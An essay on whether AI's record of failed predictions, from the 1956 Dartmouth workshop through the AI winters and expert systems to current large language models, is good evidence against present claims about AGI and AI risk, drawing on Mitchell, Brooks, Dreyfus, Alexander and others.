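# Whether AI's history of overpromising is good evidence against present claims about AGI and AI risk

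## The argument from past failures and the history behind it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make machines do things that take intelligence when people do them. Since the field began in the 1950s, researchers, companies and journalists have repeatedly announced that machines would soon match people at most intellectual work, or that some AI product would soon transform an industry. Often the predicted date passed and the machine or product had not arrived. People now commonly make similar announcements about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and some who expect AGI warn that it could be dangerous. Critics respond by pointing to the record of past AI predictions and promises and how they turned out.

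Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed old AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, an American grant-maker, put the critics' view in a sentence: people have repeatedly overhyped AI, so today's projections are probably too optimistic as well. Spelled out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI's promoters have repeatedly predicted that machines would soon reach general intelligence, or would soon be enormously useful.
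2. Those predictions failed.
3. Present claims about AGI and its risks are of the same kind.
4. So present claims will probably fail too.

As with any argument from past cases, all three premises could be true and the conclusion false, and the word "probably" allows for that. Most of the dispute is over the third premise. No two periods of AI are alike in every respect, so anyone who uses the argument has to say which similarities matter. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell points to a poor understanding of intelligence itself, which she partly blames for the overconfidence of every period. She thought that understanding was still poor, so she expected the cycle of optimism and disappointment to continue.

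The first premise is also flawed because it uses "or" to join two different achievements, general intelligence and great usefulness. Evidence that people overrated the chances of one isn't automatically evidence about the other.

### Four different claims

Somebody who objects that AI has always attracted hype may have any of four claims in mind:

- that AGI is possible at all, with no date attached;
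- that AGI will arrive by some date;
- that a particular product will be on sale, or will work, by some date;
- that AI is dangerous.

The possibility of AGI and its date stand in a one-way relation. If AGI will arrive by 2035, then AGI is possible, so a proof that it is impossible would sink the date as well. A missed date does nothing comparable to the possibility. I. J. Good, a British mathematician, guessed in 1962 that intelligent machines would set off an explosive growth of science around 1978. The year came and went, which refutes the guess and leaves open whether anyone can ever build such machines. (A long run of missed dates should cost the possibility a little, since impossible things never turn up on time. But difficult things don't either, so most of the damage falls on the belief that AGI is easy.)

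One person can hold several of these claims and be wrong about just one. In 1961 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, told a panel that if the brain is a machine, a computer with enough memory could in principle imitate it. He added that tasks such as pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer from those that existed then (quoted in Muehlhauser). The same year, according to Mitchell, Shannon expected a laboratory to produce something close to the robots of science fiction within 10 or 15 years. No such robot had appeared by 1976, but that did not weaken his other two statements.

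Claims about AI products can fail for reasons that have no bearing on whether machines could do most intellectual work. For example, a company can drop a program because it costs too much to maintain or because something cheaper comes along. Similarly, a program's success at a narrow task, such as checking orders for computer parts, is weak evidence that general intelligence is near.

Claims of danger are often conditional: if somebody builds a system with certain abilities and has no way to control it, people will come to harm. Such a claim can still be true if AGI arrives later than predicted. Missed predictions do count against the stronger claim that the harm is coming soon, because that claim depends on a forecast of when AGI will arrive. Other dangers, such as mass surveillance or job losses, don't require AGI, so failed AGI forecasts don't bear on them.

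### A short chronology

The field got its name from a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. John McCarthy, one of the four organisers, chose the name "artificial intelligence", and the Rockefeller Foundation funded the workshop.

In the 1960s ARPA, a research agency of the US Defense Department, funded the new laboratories at MIT and Stanford generously and with few conditions. Several of the field's founders predicted machines of roughly human ability within a generation. Muehlhauser places the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973.

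Funders then cut their support for AI. American funding for machine translation largely ended after a critical report in 1966 by ALPAC, a government-sponsored committee. *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book, helped turn funders away from neural networks (programs made of simple connected units that learn from examples). The British government used a 1973 report by the mathematician James Lighthill to justify ending support for AI at all but two universities, and ARPA's spending on AI fell at about the same time.

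Money returned to AI in the early 1980s for expert systems, programs that apply hand-written rules taken from human specialists. The best known, XCON, configured orders for the computer maker DEC. DEC claimed that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. The boom collapsed after 1987. The historian Thomas Haigh explains in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM) that companies which had bought software to automate expertise found they had to hire new experts to maintain it; DEC had 59 technical staff doing this by 1989, and few companies could afford that.

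When Mitchell finished her PhD in 1990, she was advised to leave the words "artificial intelligence" off her job applications. From about 2012 investment surged again, this time in deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. Mitchell credits the revival to data scraped from the web, fast parallel chips and better training methods. Predictions of human-level AI returned as well.

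Large language models have dominated the field since OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020. These neural networks learn to predict text, and developers have improved them largely by scaling, which means training larger networks on more data with more computation. They have also drawn charges of overselling. *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, Haigh's closing column in Communications of the ACM, complains in its subtitle that the label "artificial intelligence" makes customers credit the models with abilities they lack.

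AI winters are periods when funding for AI and interest in it fall after disappointed expectations, and writers on AI usually count two. *A Brief History of AI* (Toosi, Saboury and colleagues, 2022) dates the first from the cuts of the late 1960s to the 1980s. Haigh denies that it happened. In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, he shows that membership of SIGART, the Association for Computing Machinery's AI interest group, grew from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978, when the winter should have been at its worst. He allows that the few elite laboratories living on ARPA money may have suffered. Membership figures can't show that funding held up, but they are hard to reconcile with a general loss of interest.

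The word "repeatedly" in the first premise depends on counting these episodes together, but they weren't failures of the same claim. The bold predictions of general intelligence were made mostly in the 1950s and 1960s. Muehlhauser called the evidence mixed but concluded that the hype of the early 1980s was about narrow, commercially useful programs. One collection of published forecasts that he examined contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992, and all three were extrapolated from computer power and had little connection to expert systems. The collection is patchy, so there may have been others. Still, the collapse after 1987 looks like the failure of a claim about products, and anyone who uses it as evidence against predictions of AGI by a certain date needs to explain why it is relevant to them.

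### The 1984 panel

AI researchers coined the term "AI winter" during a boom. On 10 August 1984, the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) ended its conference in Austin, Texas, with a panel on whether the field could avoid or survive the "Dark Ages" of AI. The programme, which Allen (1984) had posted online that June in *AAAI 84 schedule*, conveys the mood of the time. Firms exhibited their products all week. On the morning of the panel, DARPA (formerly ARPA) presented Strategic Computing, a ten-year plan for machine intelligence with $300 million for its first three years. The suggested questions for the speakers included whether the plan was "wildly overambitious".

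The transcript, *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), appeared the next year. In it, the moderator, Drew McDermott of Yale, opens with a worst case. Within five years, Strategic Computing would collapse because its autonomous vehicles wouldn't drive, Japan would abandon its own large computing programme, every start-up would fail, big companies would lose interest, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. He said some people already called this the "AI Winter", a play on nuclear winter, the global cooling that scientists of the day feared from the soot of a nuclear war. McDermott added that he thought both this scenario and a milder version of it were unlikely. Mitchell quotes the scenario as a warning but leaves that remark out.

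Roger Schank, also of Yale, was gloomier, and he counted himself among those who had overpromised. Ten years earlier another researcher, Eugene Charniak, had told him he was promising too much, and Schank had replied that he thought he could do it all in ten years. "It's been ten years. I haven't done them," he said, and he now doubted whether fifty would be enough. He also described how a bust might start. Large companies were filling new AI groups with people who had hardly any training in the subject, and the groups would produce less than their employers expected. Company presidents would then complain about AI at the level of the Secretary of Defense, well above the officials who paid for research.

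Others on the panel were calmer. Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected a shake-out among the companies but thought government funding would hold and probably grow. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State suggested there might be an "AI dusk" instead of a winter. John McDermott, the designer of XCON, doubted that disappointed customers would leave, since people whose expectations prove wrong usually just become better informed. Yet by the end of the decade, according to Haigh in Communications of the ACM, the worst case was coming true much as it had been described. DARPA gave up its autonomous land vehicle at the end of 1987, partly because of budget cuts under President Reagan, and the expert-system industry collapsed. Most of these insiders had underestimated the bust, even though they had met expressly to guard against overconfidence.

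They worried about money and products. None of them promised AGI, and Schank said the field was "nowhere near the solution". Mitchell Waldrop, a reporter for *Science* who had spent part of that week discussing AI with members of the public, also raised the subject of danger. He called exaggerated fears the flip side of exaggerated expectations, and listed the fears of surveillance, of losing one's job and of becoming a cog in a machine. But he also said these fears were "not groundless", citing a language program that listens in on telephone calls. Excitement about a technology can inflate a fear that has some basis, so the fear's presence during a boom doesn't show whether it is justified.

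### Reference classes, base rates and likelihood ratios

How far this history should change anyone's expectations is a question about probability, and the debate over it often uses the terms "reference class" and "base rate". Suppose a builder promises to finish a kitchen by Christmas. His customer looks into his last 20 jobs and finds that he promised a date on every one and finished 4 on time. Those 20 jobs are her reference class, the set of past cases she uses to estimate how likely the new case is to turn out a certain way. The base rate is the share he finished on time, 4 in 20 or 20 per cent.

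Then the cupboards arrive three weeks early. The customer checks again and finds that materials came early on 3 of the 4 punctual jobs and 4 of the 16 late ones. A likelihood ratio is how probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Here it is 3/4 divided by 4/16, or 3. She writes the base rate as odds, 4 to 16 or 1 to 4, and multiplies by 3 to get odds of 3 to 4, a chance of about 43 per cent. Counting gives the same answer, because materials came early on 7 jobs and the builder finished 3 of those on time. The early cupboards have more than doubled the chance of finishing on time, but the builder is still more likely to finish late.

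The builder's promise has a likelihood ratio of 1. He promised to be on time both on jobs he finished on time and on jobs he finished late, so she learns nothing from hearing him promise again. His bad record therefore gives her a reason to disregard the promise as evidence and a base rate to use instead. It doesn't lower the chance that the kitchen will be on time below that base rate, because a worthless promise is not evidence that the kitchen will be late.

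The base rate depends on which past jobs the customer counts. If 5 of the 20 jobs were kitchens and the builder finished 3 of those on time, a customer who counts only kitchens starts from 60 per cent instead of 20 per cent. She can't choose between these rates by arithmetic alone. She has to know something about building, such as whether kitchens go faster than roofs or whether 3 out of 5 was luck.

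## Why some think the record justifies doubt

The more careful sceptics argue that people in AI have made the same few mistakes in reasoning since the 1950s and still make them, so it hardly matters that a language model works nothing like an expert system. A builder's record can be relevant for the same reason. If he has always estimated his finishing dates from the carpentry alone, forgetting the wait for an electrician, and still does, then his past delays are evidence about a new kitchen even if the earlier jobs were roofs.

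Counting busts is a much weaker argument, though a common one. The novelist Morrison (2025), writing for UnHerd, described two AI winters, found the same grand claims and market frenzy in the present boom, and asked who could say that this third attempt wasn't another dead end. Two cases are little evidence, and Haigh disputes one of them. Morrison also relied on a 1970 magazine quotation in which Marvin Minsky of MIT promises a machine of average human intelligence within eight years. Muehlhauser documents that Minsky denied saying it.

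### First steps

Mitchell describes four fallacies that she thinks produce overconfident forecasts. One is the assumption that narrow and general intelligence lie on a single continuum, so that any advance on a particular task is also progress towards AGI. Her examples are IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, its question-answering system Watson, and GPT-3, each of which people hailed as a step towards something far more general.

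The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who worked on machine translation, watched his colleagues make quick progress in their first year and conclude that a working system was close. He called this the first-step fallacy. His colleagues had solved many problems, but only the simplest, and the few that remained were very hard.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, found the same pattern in game playing and problem solving. In 1956 a group at Los Alamos had written a program that played poor but legal chess on a six-by-six board and could beat a beginner. Nine years later, according to Dreyfus, the only improvement was that machines could play on a full-sized board, still poorly. A program by Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice in 1960, three years after Simon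 had predicted a computer world champion within a decade. Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in school geometry, wrote in 1960 that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory by 1963, but they were not. Even Bar-Hillel, who collected failed predictions, passed on an estimate in 1959 that a reliable machine for reading print was five years away, and that deadline was also missed.

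Dreyfus also tried to explain the record. Early chess programs worked by what he called "counting out", which meant trying a move, then each possible reply, then each reply to that. If there are 30 legal moves at every turn, looking four turns ahead means checking 810,000 sequences (30 × 30 × 30 × 30). Programmers tried to prune the possibilities with rules of thumb, but every rule they had found either threw away good moves or left too many sequences to check. In the recorded commentary of a human player, Dreyfus noticed that the player first saw that a rook was undefended and only then started counting out. Newell, Shaw and Simon themselves estimated that a person examines fewer than 100 positions per move. On this account, the early programs did well at games, or parts of games, that were small enough to count out, and their success there didn't show that they would do well at the rest.

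An AI method's success on easy cases is little evidence that it will handle hard ones, because that success is about as likely if the method will eventually fail. Dreyfus joked that by one definition of progress then in use, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards the moon. But a real first step towards solving the hard cases would look the same. Telling the two apart requires a reason to expect the method to fail on hard cases, and that reason could be wrong.

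Dreyfus's reasons hold up fairly well. Muehlhauser calls his critique the most substantive of the early years and guesses, without much confidence, that he would have found it persuasive at the time. *AI prediction case study 2*, a retrospective posted on the forum LessWrong, goes further and says that Dreyfus was often right, and "right for the right reasons", for instance about the trouble computers would have with ambiguity, though not everything he wrote was correct. Chess supports him only in part. He was right to doubt Simon's deadline, which passed thirty years before Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. But Deep Blue won by counting out on a big enough machine, which the science writer Philip Ball, in Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls number-crunching.

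AI researchers gave Dreyfus little credit. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies*, Papert (1968) made fun of Dreyfus's argument that no one could reasonably expect a computer-controlled arm to move fast enough for ping-pong.

### Misjudging difficulty and ability

Mitchell thinks forecasters also misjudge which tasks are hard. In 2016 Andrew Ng, a prominent deep-learning researcher, suggested that if a person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI could probably automate it now or soon. Mitchell thinks this badly underestimates what goes on in that second. Making sense of a scene or walking down a crowded pavement feels easy because the abilities involved evolved over a very long time and work without our noticing them. Google DeepMind's researchers described the board game Go as one of "the most challenging of domains", but the psychologist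 Gary Marcus pointed out that charades, which any family can play, is much harder for a machine. Someone who ranks tasks by how hard people find them will see a computer win at Go and conclude that the hardest problems have been solved.

Some critics also argue that AI researchers choose names that overstate what their programs can do. Drew McDermott, eight years before he moderated the panel on AI's "Dark Ages", complained of "wishful mnemonics". He argued that a programmer who names the main loop of his program UNDERSTAND has assumed what he ought to prove, and should call it G0034 instead and see whether he can still convince anybody that it understands anything. Mitchell finds the same habit in the names of tests. When programs outscored people on tests of "reading comprehension" and "language understanding", news outlets reported that computers were getting better than humans at reading.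 But the tests covered very limited versions of those skills, and many let a program score well by exploiting statistical quirks in the data.

Brooks (2017), a roboticist who once ran MIT's main computer science laboratory and later began grading his own dated predictions every year, explains why such results mislead people so easily. People infer general competence from a single performance. This works for humans because human abilities go together in familiar ways, but a machine may have one ability without the others. If a stranger abroad gives us clear directions in our own language, we can sensibly go on to ask how to pay on the bus. Someone who tells us that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park can also say roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether one can eat it. The image-labelling systems of 2017 could produce the label but could not answer either question.

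The Frisbee example is out of date, since present-day chatbots answer such questions easily. That weakens any claim that the gap between performance and competence must stay as wide as it was in 2017. Inferring competence from performance is still risky, because people can see a model do well in an exam and wrongly assume it knows everything that a human who passed would know.

Brooks adds an error about trends, which he illustrates against himself. While raising research money he used to show sponsors how much storage an iPod offered for about $400. The figure doubled every year, from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 in 2007. Ten more years of doubling would have given some 160,000 gigabytes, but the best iPhone of 2017 had 256. The doubling had stopped once an iPod could hold anyone's whole music collection and customers no longer cared for more. In AI he doubted that there had been an exponential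 at all. Deep learning's success was, to him, an isolated event thirty years in the making, and no law fixed when the next one would come. (He was writing before researchers had measured how steadily scaling improves language models.)

Brooks also thinks that people confuse a working demonstration with a technology in use. In 1987, Ernst Dickmanns's team in Munich had a van drive itself for 20 kilometres on a public motorway at 90 kilometres an hour. Thirty years later, Brooks said that self-driving cars had still not reached deployment. This delay is a reason to distrust predicted dates for AI products and for AI's effects on jobs, but it is much less relevant to when a laboratory might first build an AGI.

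The remaining fallacy Mitchell identifies is that intelligence is all in the brain. The deep-learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton once reasoned that understanding documents at a human level would probably require networks as large as the brain, with trillions of connections. The largest networks then had billions, but he said "the hardware people will fix that". Mitchell objects that human thinking depends on having a body and emotions, citing research in psychology and neuroscience. She uses the same research against some warnings of danger. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a superintelligent machine that uses up the Earth's resources to make paperclips. Mitchell answers that nothing known about minds supports the idea of an intellect so powerful and yet so lacking in common sense.

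This is the most disputable of the four. An optimist could admit that the other three are mistakes in reasoning and still reject this one, which is a theory of what intelligence requires. The research she cites is about how the parts of human intelligence work together, and it may not apply to a machine built differently.

The argument as a whole also has a gap, because Mitchell and Brooks support it with examples. These can show that people reason badly about AI, but not how much this changed their predicted dates. Forecasters who avoided all these errors may have done no better. To find out, one would have to sort old forecasts by the reasoning behind them and compare their accuracy.

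### Insiders as witnesses

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, posting that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, also of Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years above 10 per cent. Ball (2026) replied a few days later in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*. The claim under the headline is that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong, and that working in the industry makes them less reliable commentators.

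Ball objects that when CNN asked Coxon how extinction might come about, Coxon cited a hacking incident that was already public, so his inside knowledge added nothing. Hubinger's figure seemed to Ball to have no basis, though Ball doesn't accuse either man of lying. He also complains that insiders use their standing in AI to speak with authority on other people's subjects. His examples are Hinton on machine consciousness, to the despair of cognitive scientists, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on eliminating all disease in a decade or so, to the despair of drug developers. In his Prospect essay, Ball adds that AI researchers have held an odd view of the mind since the field was founded, when they took chess for a hallmark of human-like intelligence.

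These are good reasons to ask a drug developer about drugs, but they are less persuasive about what next year's AI models will be able to do, since the people who build the models have usually seen more of the evidence than anyone else. Calling someone "less reliable" also requires a comparison with other forecasters. Hinton forecast that deep learning would overtake radiologists within five or perhaps ten years, and The New Republic reported after eight that it had not. That counts against Hinton, but it doesn't favour his critics unless we know what they predicted. Dreyfus, who was outside the field, did predict better than the founders of AI, though that is partly why he is famous.

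The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz is suspicious of prediction in general. In an interview with The Irish Times that September, she called predictions guesses, influenced by what the guesser wants. She points to how widely they differ and concludes that "we are clueless". In 2023 nine expert forecasters put the chance that an AI catastrophe would kill most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5 per cent. In another study, a group of 89 "superforecasters" (people with unusually good records of prediction) and other experts put the chance of extinction through AI by 2100 at 0.38 per cent.

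The questions had different deadlines and described different disasters, which explains part of that gap but hardly all of it. Such a wide spread is a fair reason to distrust any single figure, including the low ones. Véliz nevertheless thinks the superforecasters are probably nearer the truth. To support that, she needs evidence about who forecasts well, which the disagreement alone doesn't provide.

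Others look for a common cause behind warnings of doom. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming as things many people expected to end civilisation, and suggests that one social pattern may spread all such beliefs. The essay rightly grants that each prediction has its own reasoning, which readers should judge separately. An appetite for doom would help true warnings spread as well as false ones. Mitchell's fallacies are a stronger reason to doubt a forecast, because they are faults in the reasoning behind it.

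### How far the doubt goes

None of this makes AGI impossible, and the leading sceptics don't say it does. Brooks says that "of course this is possible in principle" and that he would never have gone into AI otherwise, though he wonders whether people are clever enough to achieve it. He also thinks the public probably underestimates what AI will do in the long run. Mitchell left open whether bigger networks and more data could produce real understanding. Dreyfus argued that important parts of intelligence were beyond digital computers and would require an entirely different sort of machine.

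Some go further. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Ever Live Up to Its Hype?* recalls a 1984 article, edited by the columnist, in which the computer scientist Frederick Hayes-Roth predicted that AI would soon replace experts in law, medicine and finance. When the columnist tracked him down in the 1990s, Hayes-Roth conceded that AI had fallen short and explained that a program for one specialised task can't easily be adapted to another. He was admitting to the first-step fallacy. But the columnist ends by guessing that machines will never equal human intelligence, and a failed forecast about lawyers and doctors is too little evidence for that.

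The sceptics' argument does require discounting insiders' forecasts, but the size of the discount should depend on how the forecaster arrived at the date. Someone who says AGI is near because a model won a mathematics contest is inferring general competence from one performance, and that forecast deserves a heavy discount. The discount should be lighter if the forecaster has tested the model on many unrelated kinds of work, including tasks that people find trivial. The same applies to insiders who promise cures and prosperity. If forecasters start checking for the things they used to overlook, the forecasts they got wrong for that reason should count less against them.

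## Why others think the record says little about present systems

Many people who expect AGI soon agree that the old forecasts were bad, but they don't think this matters much now. Their first reason is that anyone can test present AI systems directly.

Buying a used car shows how testing can reduce the importance of a seller's record. A seller says that a car starts well in frost. He has said the same of ten other cars and was right about two, so the buyer gives this one a 20 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 4. She tries it on five frosty mornings and it starts every time. If good cars always start in frost and bad ones start half the time, a bad car would start all five times with a probability of 1 in 32, so the likelihood ratio is 32. Her odds rise to 8 to 1, or about 89 per cent. If the seller had been right about eight cars in ten, her estimate would have risen from 80 per cent to 99.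 The difference between the two records therefore changes her estimate by 60 percentage points before the test and about 10 after it. Five more frosty starts would reduce that gap to less than half a point.

The buyer is following what the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called the requirement of total evidence. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* describes his view, a scientist's degree of belief should rest on all the relevant evidence they have. Under this rule the buyer still had to consider the seller's record, and she did, but the test outweighed it. In AI the bad record should count for even less, since it consists mostly of other people's claims about other programs.

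Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, applied similar reasoning to expertise in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007). If a famous geologist and a delinquent teenager each make a surprising claim about rocks and give no reasons, it makes sense to believe the geologist. But once a speaker has laid out the whole argument, a listener who can follow it learns little more from the speaker's standing.

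Sceptics reply that the buyer's test is only as reliable as her control over it. If the seller warms the engine before she arrives, his honesty matters again. AI companies run many of the tests on their own models and choose which results to publish, so their record of honesty still matters too. The philosopher Patrick Suppes also doubted that anyone follows Carnap's rule in practice. In *Probabilistic Inference and the Concept of Total Evidence*, he points out that statisticians often leave out some of their experimental data because using all of it would be unwieldy. An enthusiast and a critic could each claim to have weighed all the evidence while selecting quite different parts of it.

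Testing a present model can establish what that model does, and perhaps whether a product based on it will work. But nobody can yet test the system that a forecast of AGI by 2030 describes, so the forecast also depends on extrapolation, usually from measurements of scaling, and earlier forecasters extrapolated badly.

Sceptics can add that people in every boom thought their evidence was new. Bar-Hillel's colleagues really had made quick progress on translation, and DEC was using XCON. The essayist Freddie deBoer suggests a motive in *The Rage of the AI Guy*, where he says people have to fight the temptation to believe they live in a privileged time. So an announcement that this time is different is worth no more than the builder's promise. But the evidence behind it may still be new, and one has to ask whether it tests the part of the problem that remains unsolved.

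### Powered flight in 1903

The second argument is about timing. People usually start predicting an invention long before anyone can build it. As long as it hasn't arrived, every prediction that has come due has failed, whether the invention is a day away, a century away, or impossible. We therefore can't tell from a list of failures alone which of these situations we are in.

Flight is the favourite example of people who hold this view. In The Century magazine, the Wright brothers recalled that from 1885 to 1900 there was "high hope that the age of flying was at hand". Then Hiram Maxim gave up after spending $100,000, a machine paid for by the French government failed, and Otto Lilienthal and Percy Pilcher died in their experiments. The public concluded that humans would never fly and grouped advocates of flight with inventors of perpetual motion.

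Samuel Langley, an astronomer who ran the Smithsonian Institution, carried on. In May 1896 his unpiloted steam-powered model flew about 3,300 feet over the Potomac River. According to Air & Space Magazine's *This Odd Early Flying Machine Made History*, he then began boasting that he would be the first to achieve human flight, and the War Department gave him $50,000. On 7 October 1903 his full-sized machine collapsed at launch and fell into the river.

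Two days later the New York Times published an editorial called "Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly". According to IFLScience's *The New York Times Said Machines Wouldn't Fly for a Million Years*, the writer argued that if a bird with no wings needed ten thousand years to evolve flight, mathematicians and mechanics might need one million to ten million years to produce a flying machine. After Langley failed again on 8 December, the newspaper advised him to stop wasting his time, in a 10 December editorial reprinted in Futility Closet's *Pie in the Sky* (2011). One week later the Wrights made four flights at Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, the longest lasting 59 seconds.

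Pessimists Archive's *When the Wright Brothers Proved the NYtimes Wrong* concedes that the newspaper was right about Langley's machine. His design was much too weak at full size and gave the pilot hardly any control. But the editorial writer treated the faults of one design as evidence about flight in general. The Wrights had meanwhile found that the published tables of air pressure were unreliable. They measured nearly fifty wing shapes themselves, and in the autumn of 1902 they made almost a thousand glides to test their method of balancing. Those glides were much better evidence about flight than the whole history of failed machines.

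Wilbur Wright's opinion also followed the evidence. In a 1908 speech quoted in *Great Aviation Quotes*, he admitted telling his brother in 1901, when their glider had disappointed them, that men would not fly for fifty years. The better measurements came after that prediction.

Some people went on trusting the record even after the Wrights had flown. Fred Kelly, their authorised biographer, writes in *They Wouldn't Believe the Wrights Had Flown* that tram passengers saw the brothers flying near Dayton, Ohio, and came to the Daily News to ask why it had printed nothing. "We just didn't believe it," its former city editor told Kelly. The astronomer Simon Newcomb had argued in print that flying machines made no sense. The reporters had a better excuse than Kelly's story suggests, because when the Wrights invited them to watch in 1904, the engine misbehaved on both days and the machine barely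 left the ground. In France, the aviator Ferdinand Ferber read the brothers' figures and reacted more sensibly. In a letter preserved in *Octave Chanute to Wilbur Wright*, he called the experiment less grand than he had expected but still "a new fact".

Sceptics can reply that people retell the story of early flight because it ended in success. Perpetual motion had a similar record of failure in 1900, and nobody has built a perpetual motion machine since. If failures look the same before a success as they do when success is impossible, they support optimists no more than sceptics. Langley's boast also shows that direct evidence can mislead. His model flew, but it tested whether a small unpiloted craft could stay up, while the unsolved problems were strength at full size and control by a pilot. Someone who distrusted every loud promoter of flight in 1903 would have been right to do so, but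 would still have been wrong about flight.

How much a run of failures should matter depends on how many things are left to try. Suppose a woman thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that a lost letter is in a desk with eight drawers, 10 per cent for each drawer. She opens seven and finds nothing. The chance that the letter is in the desk has fallen from 80 to 33 per cent, but the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from 10 to 33 per cent. Past failures in AI could likewise make AGI seem less likely to be possible at all, but more likely to come from the next attempt. They would do so only if few obstacles remained, and nobody knows how many do. If the desk had a thousand drawers, finding seven empty would hardly change the odds for the eighth.

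### The coffeepocalypse

The third argument concerns analogies. In 2024 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander wrote an essay on Astral Codex Ten about an argument he kept hearing, that because people once worried about something that didn't happen, the dangers people fear from AI won't happen either. The latest version, which he called the "coffeepocalypse", was about coffee, which kings and queens once feared because coffee houses might lead to revolution. Alexander compared the argument to saying that AI must be a fish because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut are fish.

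He then looked for a better version of the argument. People might mean that most technologies turn out fine, but they argue the same way from overpopulation and global cooling, which aren't technologies. Or they might mean that prophets of doom have a terrible record because the world never ends. But that has nothing to do with coffee, and the people who feared overpopulation expected many deaths, not the end of everyone, and mass deaths have certainly happened.

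Alexander then noticed that his own side argues the same way. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about AI, often points out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. Alexander had thought this a good warning against calling superintelligent machines impossible. So he tried three more readings, which would have to fit the Rutherford example as well as the coffee one.

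One reason is that a single case shows that experts can be wrong, but not that they are likely to be wrong in another case. It refutes only people who claim to be absolutely certain, and few do.

Another is that the example is meant to remind listeners of many similar ones, such as the panics over marijuana and violent video games. Alexander answers with a list of dangers that people took too lightly, including tobacco and leaded petrol. To draw a conclusion from either list, one would have to show whether needless panics or ignored dangers are more common. He describes that task as somewhere between "nobody has done it" and "impossible in principle".

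The last reading treats the coffee panic as one small piece of evidence among many, much as good tanks are one small reason to expect an army to win. Alexander replies that its value depends on how the speaker found it. Someone who goes looking for a needless panic will always find one, so the example is almost no evidence. A past worry drawn at random would be slightly better evidence. He ends by admitting that he still doesn't understand why the argument persuades people.

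In a footnote he adds that the fears about coffee weren't even foolish, since people did organise revolutions in coffee houses. In *the doomers were right*, the blogger algon33 says the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun has compared fears of AI to fears of coffee, and replies that many old warnings came true: machines did put textile workers out of work, and books did reduce memorisation. The blogger grants that the harms were often smaller than people feared and that the benefits outweighed them. algon33 only asserts some of the examples, such as the claim that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read complex works. The example of the textile workers is stronger, and people now remember that warning as a mistake mainly because everyone else gained.

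Alexander's readers offered better versions of the argument. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested that people are relying on a rule of thumb that threats usually come to nothing when the person describing them stands to gain from being believed. Another discussed the habit of falsely quoting Plato on the bad behaviour of the young. If elders make the same complaint in every century, perhaps they would make it whatever the young were like. Both commenters gave a reason why the old case resembles the new one, which the coffee argument lacks, but neither counted any cases.

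Mitchell also gives such a reason when she argues that AI researchers keep making the same few mistakes. Alexander's objection therefore defeats the coffee argument but not hers.

### A record on the other side

The journalist Dylan Matthews changed his mind about AI risk because of a different track record. In 2015 he attended a conference of effective altruists, people who try to do the most good they can with their money and careers, where many talked about AI risk. He wrote in Vox that speculation about a technology that didn't exist was distracting them from the world's poorest people. In *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), he says it is extremely obvious that he was wrong.

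Part of his old reasoning was that if AI were going to matter so much, mainstream computer scientists and insurers would have been preparing for it. He has since decided that such institutions are worse at prediction than he thought, or less interested in it. He has also dropped a general distaste for futurism, and he now has much more trust in the people who were predicting transformative AI a decade ago.

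Matthews names several people from the conference. Chris Olah helped found the study of what goes on inside neural networks and co-founded Anthropic, Amanda Askell shapes the personality of Anthropic's model Claude, and Buck Shlegeris founded the safety group Redwood Research. Matthews also cites three forecasters. Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford did well at predicting what AI would do in 2025 but underestimated AI companies' revenue. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 report projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026, and Matthews puts the likely figure at $650–700 billion.

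Matthews chose these names eleven years later. He says he doesn't remember everyone he talked to at the conference, and the people he does remember are ones who became prominent. He also says Askell and Shlegeris weren't yet working on AI safety full-time. He credits the group with being open to the idea that AI might improve quickly and matter enormously, which is much harder to get wrong than a predicted date.

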